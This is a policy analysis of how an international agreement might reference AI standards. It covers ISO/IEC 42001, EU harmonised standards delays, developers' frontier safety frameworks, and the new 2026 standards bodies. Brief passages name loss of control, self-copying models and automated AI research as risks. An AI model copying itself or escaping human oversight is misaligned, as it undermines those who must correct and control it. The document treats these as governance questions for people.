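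By October 2025 the delay was so serious that CEN and CENELEC decided, according to Nannini and colleagues, to publish six of the most delayed drafts after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual second vote. They aimed to finish by the end of 2026. The Commission agreed to have drafts assessed before the enquiry rather than after it. Skipping the second vote saves months, but national bodies lose the chance to reject changes made in response to their comments.

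The Commission now wants wider reform of European standard-setting. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports the October 2026 proposals to make the process faster and give smaller companies more of a say. A month later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the AI standards are developed. Speed and openness may conflict, because wider participation and public scrutiny usually take time.

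### Did late standards cause the postponement?

The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have applied.

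The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons in its recitals, the numbered explanations at the start. Recital 2 attributes a heavier burden than expected to delays in both the standards and the national bodies and procedures for supervising the law. Recital 40, which justifies the new dates, cites the same delays and the late arrival of "common specifications, and alternative guidance".

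The official texts describe late standards as one of several causes, and the Parliament's timeline also calls them "one of the reasons". The recitals do not rank the causes. Since the standards and the national authorities were late at the same time, nobody can tell whether either delay alone would have been enough.

If the standards bodies miss a deadline, the Act allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself, as common specifications. Meeting these gives the same presumption of conformity as meeting the standards. The Commission did not write any before the duties were due to start, so it shares responsibility for the delay with CEN and CENELEC.

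Recitals also include only the reasons lawmakers chose to give. In July 2025, more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause, and the amendment was part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law. Late standards gave supporters of a delay a strong argument, but some of them might have wanted a delay anyway.

The duties never legally depended on the standards. Providers could have met the duties by other means from August 2026, though at greater cost and with less certainty. Lawmakers still decided that the missing standards and authorities would make the duties too costly to apply on time. In practice, an optional standard can therefore become almost a condition for enforcing the law.

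The ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained that, under the Commission's November 2025 proposal, the high-risk rules would have applied only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place. The proposal set December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and made those dates the start dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, even if the standards are late again, although the EU could pass another postponement.

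### What a treaty could copy

A treaty could copy the EU's basic sequence, in which a public authority checks each edition before it has any legal effect. Judging by EN 18286, the check need not take long. The Commission listed that standard about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it, and some 41 months after the first request. One standard is limited evidence, and the Commission had followed the drafting closely, but most of the 41 months clearly went into writing and agreeing the text.

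The start date deserves as much care as the choice of edition. If a treaty's duties began only when a standard was ready, a divided committee could postpone them by failing to agree, and a government or company that wanted no limits could do the same by repeatedly objecting. A fixed date prevents this, but the treaty would then need a fallback in case the standard was late, such as interim rules the parties had already agreed.

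The EU could also correct its plan fairly quickly. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force and bound every member state at once. Treaty parties that had duties but no standards would usually have to negotiate an amendment and then wait for each state to ratify it. They might stop enforcing the duties in the meantime.

The biggest difference is that most treaties have no body like the European Commission, which can request a standard, pay for some of the work, send officials to the meetings, refuse the result, and write its own rules if nothing suitable arrives. An assembly of states could keep a list of standards, but its members would have to agree on which ones are good enough, and they would need technical staff to advise them. The assembly also could not require ISO or IEC to write anything.

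If a treaty named ISO/IEC 42001, European developers would also need to meet two standards, the ISO standard for the treaty and EN 18286 for the presumption under Article 17. Much of the work would overlap, but a certificate for one would not prove compliance with the other. Negotiators could avoid some of this duplication by accepting regional standards that meet the treaty's own requirements.

The EU's experience offers much less guidance for frontier AI. Article 40 allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It instead points developers to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity. The delays so far concern recruitment software, medical devices and similar systems, whose possible harms regulators already understand fairly well. Agreeing on standards for the dangerous capabilities of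 frontier models will probably be harder.

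## Can these standards address the dangerous capabilities of frontier models?

Frontier models could help people cause serious harm that they cannot cause now, such as making a biological weapon or shutting down a power grid. An agreement meant to prevent this has to specify which capabilities are dangerous, how developers should test for them, what test result is too high, and what a developer must do when a model reaches that level. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 set out a process in which each developer decides these points for itself.

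AI companies usually express "too high" as a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares this with a risk threshold, which limits the harm directly. A capability threshold might be that the model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while a risk threshold might be that the model must not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. The paper argues that risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so it recommends using them to set capability thresholds and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. The two ISO/IEC standards contain neither kind of threshold.

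### What the texts contain

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is India's identical adoption of ISO/IEC 42001. Its table of contents lists tasks for an organisation, such as "AI risk assessment" and "Internal audit", but no heading refers to a specific model capability. According to a note to the definitions, the organisation sets its own AI objectives.

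Annex C is the most likely place for a dangerous capability to be mentioned, because it suggests sources of risk for organisations to consider. The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) gives seven: a complex environment, lack of transparency, the level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system's life cycle and the readiness of the technology. These are reasons an AI system might fail or be hard to control, but a model could help a terrorist while working exactly as designed. Annex C also names safety and security as possible objectives, but the whole annex is optional. ISO/IEC 23894 has a similar list of risk sources.

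Neither standard specifies a test. ISO and IEC write in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 that the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and that organisations can draw on other frameworks and their own experience. A developer has to define how it will check its system and what counts as a pass, but it could meet that requirement without testing the model's knowledge of biology.

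ISO 31000, the general guide on which ISO/IEC 23894 builds, lists not starting or not continuing an activity as one possible way to treat a risk, so a developer can choose another treatment instead of stopping.

These gaps exist because the standards have a broad purpose. A threshold for help with pathogens would be irrelevant to most organisations that use the standards.

### A certified developer finds a biological risk

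Suppose a developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 trains a new model and includes it in the scope of its management system. It runs a trial in which people with basic laboratory training try to plan the production of a known pathogen. Those who use the model get much further than those who use only the internet, so the model gives real help towards a biological weapon. ISO/IEC 42001 then takes the developer through these steps:

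1. The developer repeats its risk assessment, because a new model is a significant change. It estimates how likely and how serious misuse would be and compares the result with its own risk criteria.
2. It assesses the model's impact on people and society. This assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a biological attack clearly belongs in it.
3. It records the results. It can show the impact assessment to outsiders but does not have to.
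4. It chooses safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or giving access only to approved laboratories, and compares them with the controls in Annex A.
5. Managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.
6. After release, the developer monitors the results, audits itself and reports to top management, which reviews the system at planned intervals.

Whether the developer may release the model depends on its own risk criteria. If they rule out any real help towards a weapon that could kill thousands, the developer has to hold the model back or make it safe. But it might instead multiply likelihood by severity, like the medical chatbot companies in the earlier example. An attack with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 would then score 5, compared with the chatbot's 12. If the developer accepts scores up to 10, it can release the model without further safeguards.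 ISO/IEC 42001 allows this method for catastrophic risks, though it does not recommend it.

The developer also decides whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Once published, they can never be recalled. The developer doesn't have to warn a government unless a law requires it to, and it can keep training a more capable model in the meantime.

The developer may not have had to run the trial at all. An auditor who knew about biological risks could object that the impact assessment had overlooked a foreseeable misuse, but one who didn't might accept a file that dealt only with privacy and accuracy. The audit might also come too late, since a developer can release several models between yearly audits.

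### What developers' own frameworks add

Developers have tried to fill this gap with frontier safety frameworks, their published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and responding to what they find. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts chemical and biological capabilities into three tiers. A model reaches tier 2 if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole process without human intervention.

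The model in the example would probably be in tier 2. OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model unless safeguards bring its remaining risk down to an acceptable level. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the framework names the capability, describes a threshold and contains a rule against release. However, OpenAI judges for itself how much remaining risk is acceptable, and it can rewrite the tiers.

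The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI developers, says in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that the industry has separate frameworks because conventional risk management may not be adequate for some of the most severe risks. One reason it gives is that developers have to prepare for capabilities that have not yet emerged. The Forum's members have an interest in governments accepting rules that the developers wrote, but the example of the pathogen trial supports the point.

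*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, compares in detail the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51, the guide to product safety standards. It does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 closely, so its results apply to that standard only as far as the standard uses a similar process.

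The documents matched best on organisation. Both kinds give responsibility to senior people, call for outside views and expect regular updates. Some developers also assess risk both before and after they add safeguards, as Guide 51 recommends. The main differences were:

| Stage | ISO and IEC risk standards | Developers' frameworks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Criteria take account of likelihood and consequences | Capability thresholds, mostly in words, with little explanation of why they sit where they do |
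| Finding risks | Procedures for a broad search, with no set list | A set list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Analysing risks | Several methods, leading to an estimate of likelihood and severity | Mainly tests of the model, with no clear link to likelihood or severity |
| Making decisions | A wide range of possible actions, and a record of the reasons | Specific results, such as withholding release |
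| Adding safeguards | General advice, such as removing the source of the risk | Specific measures, such as misuse filters and staged release |

The frameworks also covered some matters that the general standards leave out. Several set up channels for reporting serious incidents, and some used a quick test to decide whether a model needed a fuller one. Meta's even linked its thresholds to the instruction "stop development".

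The standards were stronger than the frameworks on reasoning. A framework might set one threshold for biology and another for cyberattacks without showing that the two represent similar amounts of risk. The standards call for organisations to state how they measure risk and what they don't know. A developer that used both frameworks and standards would know what to look for and would have to explain the limits of its knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two in future standards.

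Their study compared published documents, not conduct. Companies may do more than they publish, or less, and some have changed their frameworks since 2025.

### Would a later edition close the gap?

A supporter of dynamic reference could answer that SC 42 will add the missing thresholds in a later edition. Whether it can depends on why they are missing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that people largely developed the existing AI standards before general-purpose models came to dominate the field. They name ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards that mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. They then go through the stages of risk management and sort the unsolved problems into three classes:

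- Experts do not agree on the science or the technique. For example, nobody knows how to design capability tests that stay valid as models improve.
- Frontier AI does not fit established risk management. For example, companies set limits on abilities, whereas safety industries set limits on harm.
- Experts broadly agree on what to do, but organisations do it badly or not at all. For example, most do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

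A new edition would help most where established methods do not fit frontier models, because a committee can rewrite the methods. Where the science is unsettled, the committee has nothing reliable to write down yet. Where companies neglect a step that experts already accept, the parties need inspectors and penalties more than a new edition. Following the latest edition would therefore solve only part of the problem, even if SC 42 worked quickly.

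Intended use is one area where the old methods suit frontier models poorly. Under safety standards, a manufacturer begins by stating what its product is for. The maker of an insulin pump can do this in a sentence, then consider how patients might misuse the pump. A frontier model can write software, explain a virus or plan a holiday, and its abilities also depend on the user's instructions and the tools connected to it. Another company can retrain it for a purpose its developer never considered. Developers therefore have to look well beyond intended use, but Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

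Setting an acceptable level of risk is harder still. American aviation rules say that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flight by a single aircraft. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Regulators can use such limits because engineers have long records of how parts fail. Frontier developers use capability thresholds instead.

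A capability test cannot supply the missing number by itself. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. On average, one succeeds every 100 years. If a model makes success five times as likely, one succeeds every 20 years. If only ten people a year try, the same model shortens the average wait from 1,000 years to 200. The developer's test might reveal the fivefold increase, but it cannot show how many people will try. These figures are invented, and there is too little history of real attacks to replace them with good ones. Developers can ask experts to estimate the missing numbers, although researchers have hardly studied how well this works for frontier AI.

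Developers also disagree about what to compare a new model with. Many look at marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to some baseline, which may be the internet, the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each of eight generations adds 10% to the risk of the one before, the total risk more than doubles, even though each increase looks small. OpenAI avoids this in its tier 2 by comparing models with the tools of 2021. A committee could fairly easily write a fixed baseline into a standard, so a new edition could reduce this problem.

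### Should ISO and IEC standardise the frontier at all?

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies should leave the newest problems to others. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people who use them in government and industry, and people at rival bodies. Their case study was whether ISO and similar bodies could write fairness standards that reduce harmful bias in language models.

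The interviewees respected the formal bodies for their careful procedures and wide membership but doubted that these bodies could keep up with AI. ISO projects take 18, 24 or 36 months. Faster procedures exist, but they involve less scrutiny and are still slow compared with AI development. Wider participation can add delay, because newcomers sometimes reopen points on which the committee had nearly agreed.

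The committee's knowledge also depends on who attends. According to the interviewees, some large technology companies place experts in several national committees and so influence more than one country's vote. Several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent. They preferred faster industry groups, had no tradition of writing formal standards, and had little reason to learn because their models work without a shared technical standard.

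Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should focus on "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is well established, and especially on rules for processes and management. They would leave "leading-edge" matters to faster partners, such as industry groups and government AI safety institutes, which could write detailed technical specifications. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test its models, and a partner's document would set out the current tests.

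The two researchers do not claim that their case, fairness, represents all of AI governance, and catastrophic risk differs from it. Countries disagree about what is fair. One interviewee noted that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting hiring discrimination would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. But hardly any government thinks that companies should help people make biological weapons, so a committee might agree much more easily on the goal of preventing this.

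Agreement on the details could be harder for dangerous capabilities than for bias. An expert on bias can publish the test questions and the model's answers, but a good test of biological ability may contain information that would help an attacker, and governments keep some of the relevant knowledge secret. A committee of dozens of national bodies is a poor place to discuss hazardous or secret information. The argument about speed applies to both subjects, but more strongly to dangerous capabilities, because a test may need replacing with each new generation of models.

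### The case for process rules

The ISO and IEC standards can still be useful for frontier risks. The duty to reassess each new model goes out of date much more slowly than a capability threshold, which can become obsolete when models improve or researchers find a better test.

Records also matter, because an inspector investigating the pathogen trial would want to know who saw the results, what safeguards they considered and who accepted the remaining risk. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 should be able to produce records of all this. Without a system for keeping them, a company might struggle to prove that it applied its threshold, even a strict one.

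ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that sell it. This is valuable because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases. If a treaty required developers to include unreleased models in their management systems, the duty to assess would begin before release.

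Developers treat the standard as relevant. OpenAI lists it first among the risk management standards that inform its framework, and Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as one of its early users. This is evidence that the standard is compatible with work on frontier risks, but it does not show that the standard is enough. OpenAI added its own tiers because a general management standard did not include them.

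In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue more broadly that private standards are better than the realistic alternatives, mainly government regulation, without claiming they are ideal. Regulators move slowly and learn about new technology late. EU officials had spent more than a year drafting the AI Act around systems with specific uses when ChatGPT forced them to rethink it. People who build AI know what is coming and can revise their standards sooner.

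That last advantage depends on frontier developers participating in the standards body. Mueller and Yoo find it hard to imagine developers being surprised by advances they made themselves. This is reasonable for an industry group of frontier developers, but much less convincing for SC 42 if companies such as OpenAI rarely take part. Their argument covers many kinds of standards body, so it may support the faster partners that Roberts and Ziosi recommend at least as much as it supports ISO.

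They also value private standards because adoption is voluntary. Standards have to compete on quality, and companies can abandon a bad one. A treaty that made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory would end that competition, while accepting it as one way to comply would preserve more of it.

Mueller and Yoo themselves warn against writing standards too early. In the 1980s ISO, with the support of many governments, planned a set of internet standards in advance. The result was too complicated, and engineers adopted a rival set that had already worked in practice. An unproven safety standard could do more damage than an unused network standard, because it might give people a false sense of safety. If a treaty pressed SC 42 to produce capability thresholds by a fixed date, the committee might well publish numbers that nobody had good reason to trust.

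### What a reference could secure

Suppose a treaty requires conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, the developer in the example releases its model, and someone uses it in an attack. Investigators could find out what the developer knew, which safeguards it chose and whether it followed its own plan. If it followed the plan, it would have complied with the standard, and the other parties would have no ground for complaint under the treaty.

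A dynamic reference would change this result only if SC 42 added firm limits on dangerous capabilities, and its published plans give no sign that it will. SC 42 might also be wise not to add them, since most users of ISO/IEC 42001 will never build a frontier model.

The parties would have to put the limit in the treaty itself or in another document it refers to. ISO/IEC 42001 would then become more useful, because the auditor could compare the result of the pathogen trial with a limit that the company had not written.

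## What else could an agreement refer to for frontier risks?

Some documents cover the dangerous capabilities that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out. The best known are the developers' own frontier safety frameworks. The EU, an industry forum and several government institutes have also written or planned such texts, and companies began setting up new standards bodies in 2026. Before citing any of these texts, a drafter would need to know who writes it, who can change it and how fast, whether it has a stable dated version, and whether it sets capability thresholds or only procedures.

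### Developers' own frameworks

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In the first version, from August 2024, METR found that every framework it studied used capability thresholds, covering dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or automate AI research.

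A treaty could hardly require all developers to follow one company's framework, because that company would then write the rules for its competitors. A more natural clause is "each developer shall follow its published frontier safety framework". This is a dynamic reference to a document that the developer can change on its own. Suppose that in March a new model reaches a risk tier that bars its release. The developer could raise the threshold for that tier in April and release the model in May, and it would have complied with the clause throughout.

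Developers do make changes of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its main document on severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would no longer test models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people on a large scale, and would rely on its terms of use and on monitoring instead. Under the sample clause, OpenAI's treaty duty to run those tests would have ended when it published the revision.

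The same revision added that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including publicly announcing any such change. But if every developer had a similar provision, one careless release by a company outside the treaty could loosen the duties of every company the treaty covers.

OpenAI also expects to update its newer Frontier Governance Framework as its "processes and regulatory requirements change". That is reasonable for a company, but a treaty reference to the framework would be circular, because the treaty would rely on a document that is itself revised to follow the law.

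California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers' own frameworks. A large developer must publish its framework and comply with it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This lets outsiders see that a company has weakened a rule, but doesn't stop the company from doing so.

A treaty could instead freeze each framework as it stood on a certain date. Developers could then do more than they had promised but not less. However, a company that entered the field later would have no framework to freeze.

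### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a text on frontier risks that public authorities have accepted and developers do not control. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission led the drafting, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. The final version was published in July 2025, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models.

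The chapter lists the risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation overlaps with the risk that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework three months earlier. By signing the code, which it could not rewrite, OpenAI agreed to assess a version of that risk again.

However, the code does not set capability thresholds itself. It requires each signatory to define its own risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. That is still more than ISO/IEC 42001 requires, because a developer can't leave biological weapons off its list of risks, and the Commission's AI Office can question the tiers the developer chooses.

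The July 2025 text would suit a static reference because it has a date and fairly definite wording about what signatories "will" do. Drafting it took about ten months, so a thorough revision could probably arrive much sooner than a new edition of an ISO standard. But the EU would run that revision, even if foreign companies and experts took part. A treaty that followed the latest version would therefore let EU institutions change the other parties' obligations, a power those parties would not have over the EU. Signing is also voluntary, and a treaty that made the chapter compulsory would impose it on Meta, which refused to sign in 2025.

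### The Frontier Model Forum's reports

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, publishes technical reports on how to carry out the frameworks. The first, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025), deals with testing for dangerous capabilities. Developers start with threat modelling, in which they work with specialists to identify who might cause harm and how, and then choose tests to match.

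A treaty could easily cite the report because it has a date, but it would be much harder to define what conforming to it means. The Frontier Model Forum calls the report a snapshot of current practices in a fast-moving science, and says that developers use different methods depending on their resources, the abilities they expect the model to have and how they plan to release it. A company with a small testing budget could cite that passage to defend a small test.

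A later report in the series, on safeguards, is similar. In it, the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers who publish a model's weights may need different measures from those who keep the model on their own servers, and that the choice also depends on the "target levels of residual risk", which each developer sets. These reports can help an inspector learn what competent companies do, but they are not written as rules, and neither a static nor a dynamic reference would make them rules.

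### Government institutes

Government institutes have the technical knowledge without the commercial interest. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023. On 12 October 2026 it announced a plan to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear during development, before release.

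A treaty could not cite this plan as a standard, because any formal standard would come after the best practice. If the AI Security Institute finished a document in 2027 and SC 42 then took the 36 months that ISO and IEC normally allow, the standard would appear in 2030. The institute also says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the goodwill of the companies it advises. If a treaty turned the institute's advice into binding rules, companies might share less with it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, includes the missing power of access in its list of gaps in British policy. First on that list is defining the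 harms and the acceptable risks. So Britain, which has one of the most experienced institutes, has yet to settle the limit that a treaty would need.

The institutes also work together in an international network, which finished its first best practice guidance around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Guidance from this group would have more influence abroad than a British document. However, it covers how to evaluate AI systems well, so a developer could use it to run the pathogen trial but not to decide which result should stop a release.

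The names of these bodies change, which is a small problem for anyone drafting a reference to them. The network began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in 2025. The American centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in September 2026, but by October the UK institute was referring to what is apparently the same body as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A treaty that cited any of these bodies would need to specify what happens if its name or mandate changes.

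### The new bodies of 2026

Several organisations that might write firmer rules are only just starting.

The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts, is meant to turn broad standards into criteria that an outside assessor can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes "open, modular specifications" covering the supply chain, from models to the applications built on them. Such criteria address a weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, which gives an auditor few definite things to test. But the announcement describes only specifications that Appia has yet to develop.

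OpenAI also says in the announcement that it takes part in SC 42. This weakens the complaint Roberts and Ziosi heard in their interviews that the company was largely absent from formal standards work. Appia may therefore supplement ISO's standards, and a treaty that cited ISO could benefit from Appia's work without naming Appia.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which cites a report by the technology news site The Information. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and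 would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped in September to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it seems not to have launched by early December.

The companies modeled their plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA must submit rule changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that can reject them. Stan reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The plan now lacks a government supervisor, which is the part of the FINRA model that would matter most to a treaty. If an agreement followed the Authority's latest rules, three companies could change the duties of states without approval from any public body.

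The American government is pursuing its own standards through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The phrase "internal controls" suggests rules on how a company supervises itself, closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a limit on what a model can do.

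The White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by complying with qualifying federal standards, to the extent that these are substantially equivalent. Those federal standards do not exist yet, so the states have accepted future texts in advance, but only if they are about as strict as state law. A dynamic reference with this condition is a good deal safer than one without it, because a weak revision would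 not count.

As of early December 2026, the candidates compare as follows:

| Text | Who writes it | Who can change it, and how fast | Dated text to cite? | Thresholds or procedures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety framework | The developer | The developer, at any time | Usually | Thresholds, mostly in words |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Independent experts, for the Commission | The EU; the first version took about ten months | Yes, July 2025 | Procedures, including a duty to set one's own tiers |
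| Frontier Model Forum reports | An industry group | The Forum, without an outside vote | Yes, from April 2025 | Descriptions of current practice |
| UK institute's best practice | The institute, with developers | The institute, once it has a text | Not yet | Not yet known |
| Institutes' network guidance | Ten members, including the EU | The members | Yes, 2026 | Procedures for evaluation |
| Appia specifications | A foundation that OpenAI helped to found | The foundation | None named in OpenAI's announcement | Criteria for assessors |
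| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | The planned body | No | Planned rules on testing, incidents and auditors |
| White House accord's minimum standards | Still to come | Still to come | Due 31 January 2027 | Internal controls |

### What OpenAI proposes for the international level

OpenAI has gone further than its competitors in describing how national and international standards might fit together. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, calls for "complementary national and international frontier standards", along with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Under the proposal, the United States would lead the effort.

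According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the proposal would build on the existing safety institutes and run through the American centre and national industry bodies. The standards could cover three subjects:

- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that take on more of the work of developing their successors, and how much research inside a company already happens without people;
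- human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

All three are much closer to current frontier risks than anything in SC 42's published programme. They would also give an agreement common measurements, which it badly needs because governments can't compare developers in different countries until those developers measure the same things in the same way. But measuring a danger doesn't limit it. A common scale for automated research could show that a company had moved from level 2 to level 4 without requiring it to stop at level 3.

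OpenAI's text rules out the strongest kind of dynamic reference. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and governments would decide "whether and how to incorporate these standards into their own legal systems". Each state could therefore refuse a new edition. This avoids the consent problem that a compulsory "latest edition" clause creates, but two rival states could follow different editions, or one could follow none.

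OpenAI wants firmer rules at home. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asks Congress for mandatory safety rules based on capabilities. He also wants governments to agree on "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". These bars would be thresholds, but he does not propose any numbers. He writes that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", and OpenAI had already argued in its June 2026 blueprint for federal rules that new institutions should revise standards as evidence comes in. OpenAI clearly prefers standards that are updated over time, with governments deciding what to adopt.

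### How much is closeness to the risk worth?

These texts cover the relevant dangers better than ISO's standards do. The people who write them, some of whom have run the tests, can also revise them faster, in months.

The texts' weaknesses matter more for a dynamic reference than for a static one, because most of the organizations that issue them give outsiders less protection against a bad revision than ISO and IEC's voting rules do. A company can rewrite its own framework without an outside vote, and reports on the Standards Authority do not describe how it would adopt a change.

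Companies that help write binding rules have a reason to keep them lenient. They may also want some rules to be strict, since an expensive test that a large developer already runs can be a barrier to smaller rivals. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and says accountable public standards should replace that system. It would be strange for a treaty to make the system permanent by requiring states to follow whatever the laboratories decide next.

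For now, the EU's chapter is probably the best text for a static reference, because outsiders led the drafting and it names the risks. The parties would still have to add the limits. None of the texts is a good candidate for a compulsory dynamic reference, but they could be useful in a weaker role, for example as evidence of what a competent developer would have tested at the time. An inspector could then compare a company's pathogen trial with the newest guidance, and the company could explain why it had used another method.

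### Would China accept a rule written in these bodies?

An agreement on frontier AI would be worth much less without China, and China has no seat in most of these bodies. It is not one of the ten members of the institutes' network. METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks includes no Chinese developer, although Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, committed in Seoul in 2024 to write one. SC 42 is slow, but its members include China and dozens of other countries.

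Judging by its official statements, China seems unlikely to accept a dynamic reference. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and supported discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 favoured developing technical standards through ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Both statements predate the bodies of 2026, so neither rejects any particular clause. But a promise to follow the future decisions of a US-led group in which China has no vote would conflict sharply with both statements.

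OpenAI says that its proposed standards should not favour any company or country. It may be sincere, and it seems to have had diplomacy in mind, since it published the proposal three days before the White House was due to host Xi Jinping. But one section of the proposal is headed "The United States should lead", and Chinese negotiators would surely quote it.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version a year later. The United States would almost certainly refuse to bind American developers to "the latest version" of that document, however sensible the current text is, and better drafting wouldn't change that.

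With a static reference, by contrast, Chinese experts could examine the network's 2026 guidance on evaluation, repeat the tests on Chinese models and report any that worked badly. China could then accept that text and decide separately whether to accept the next version. American experts could do the same with a Chinese test. This would be slow, and each side might suspect the other of designing tests to favour its own companies, but neither would have to accept text it had not seen.

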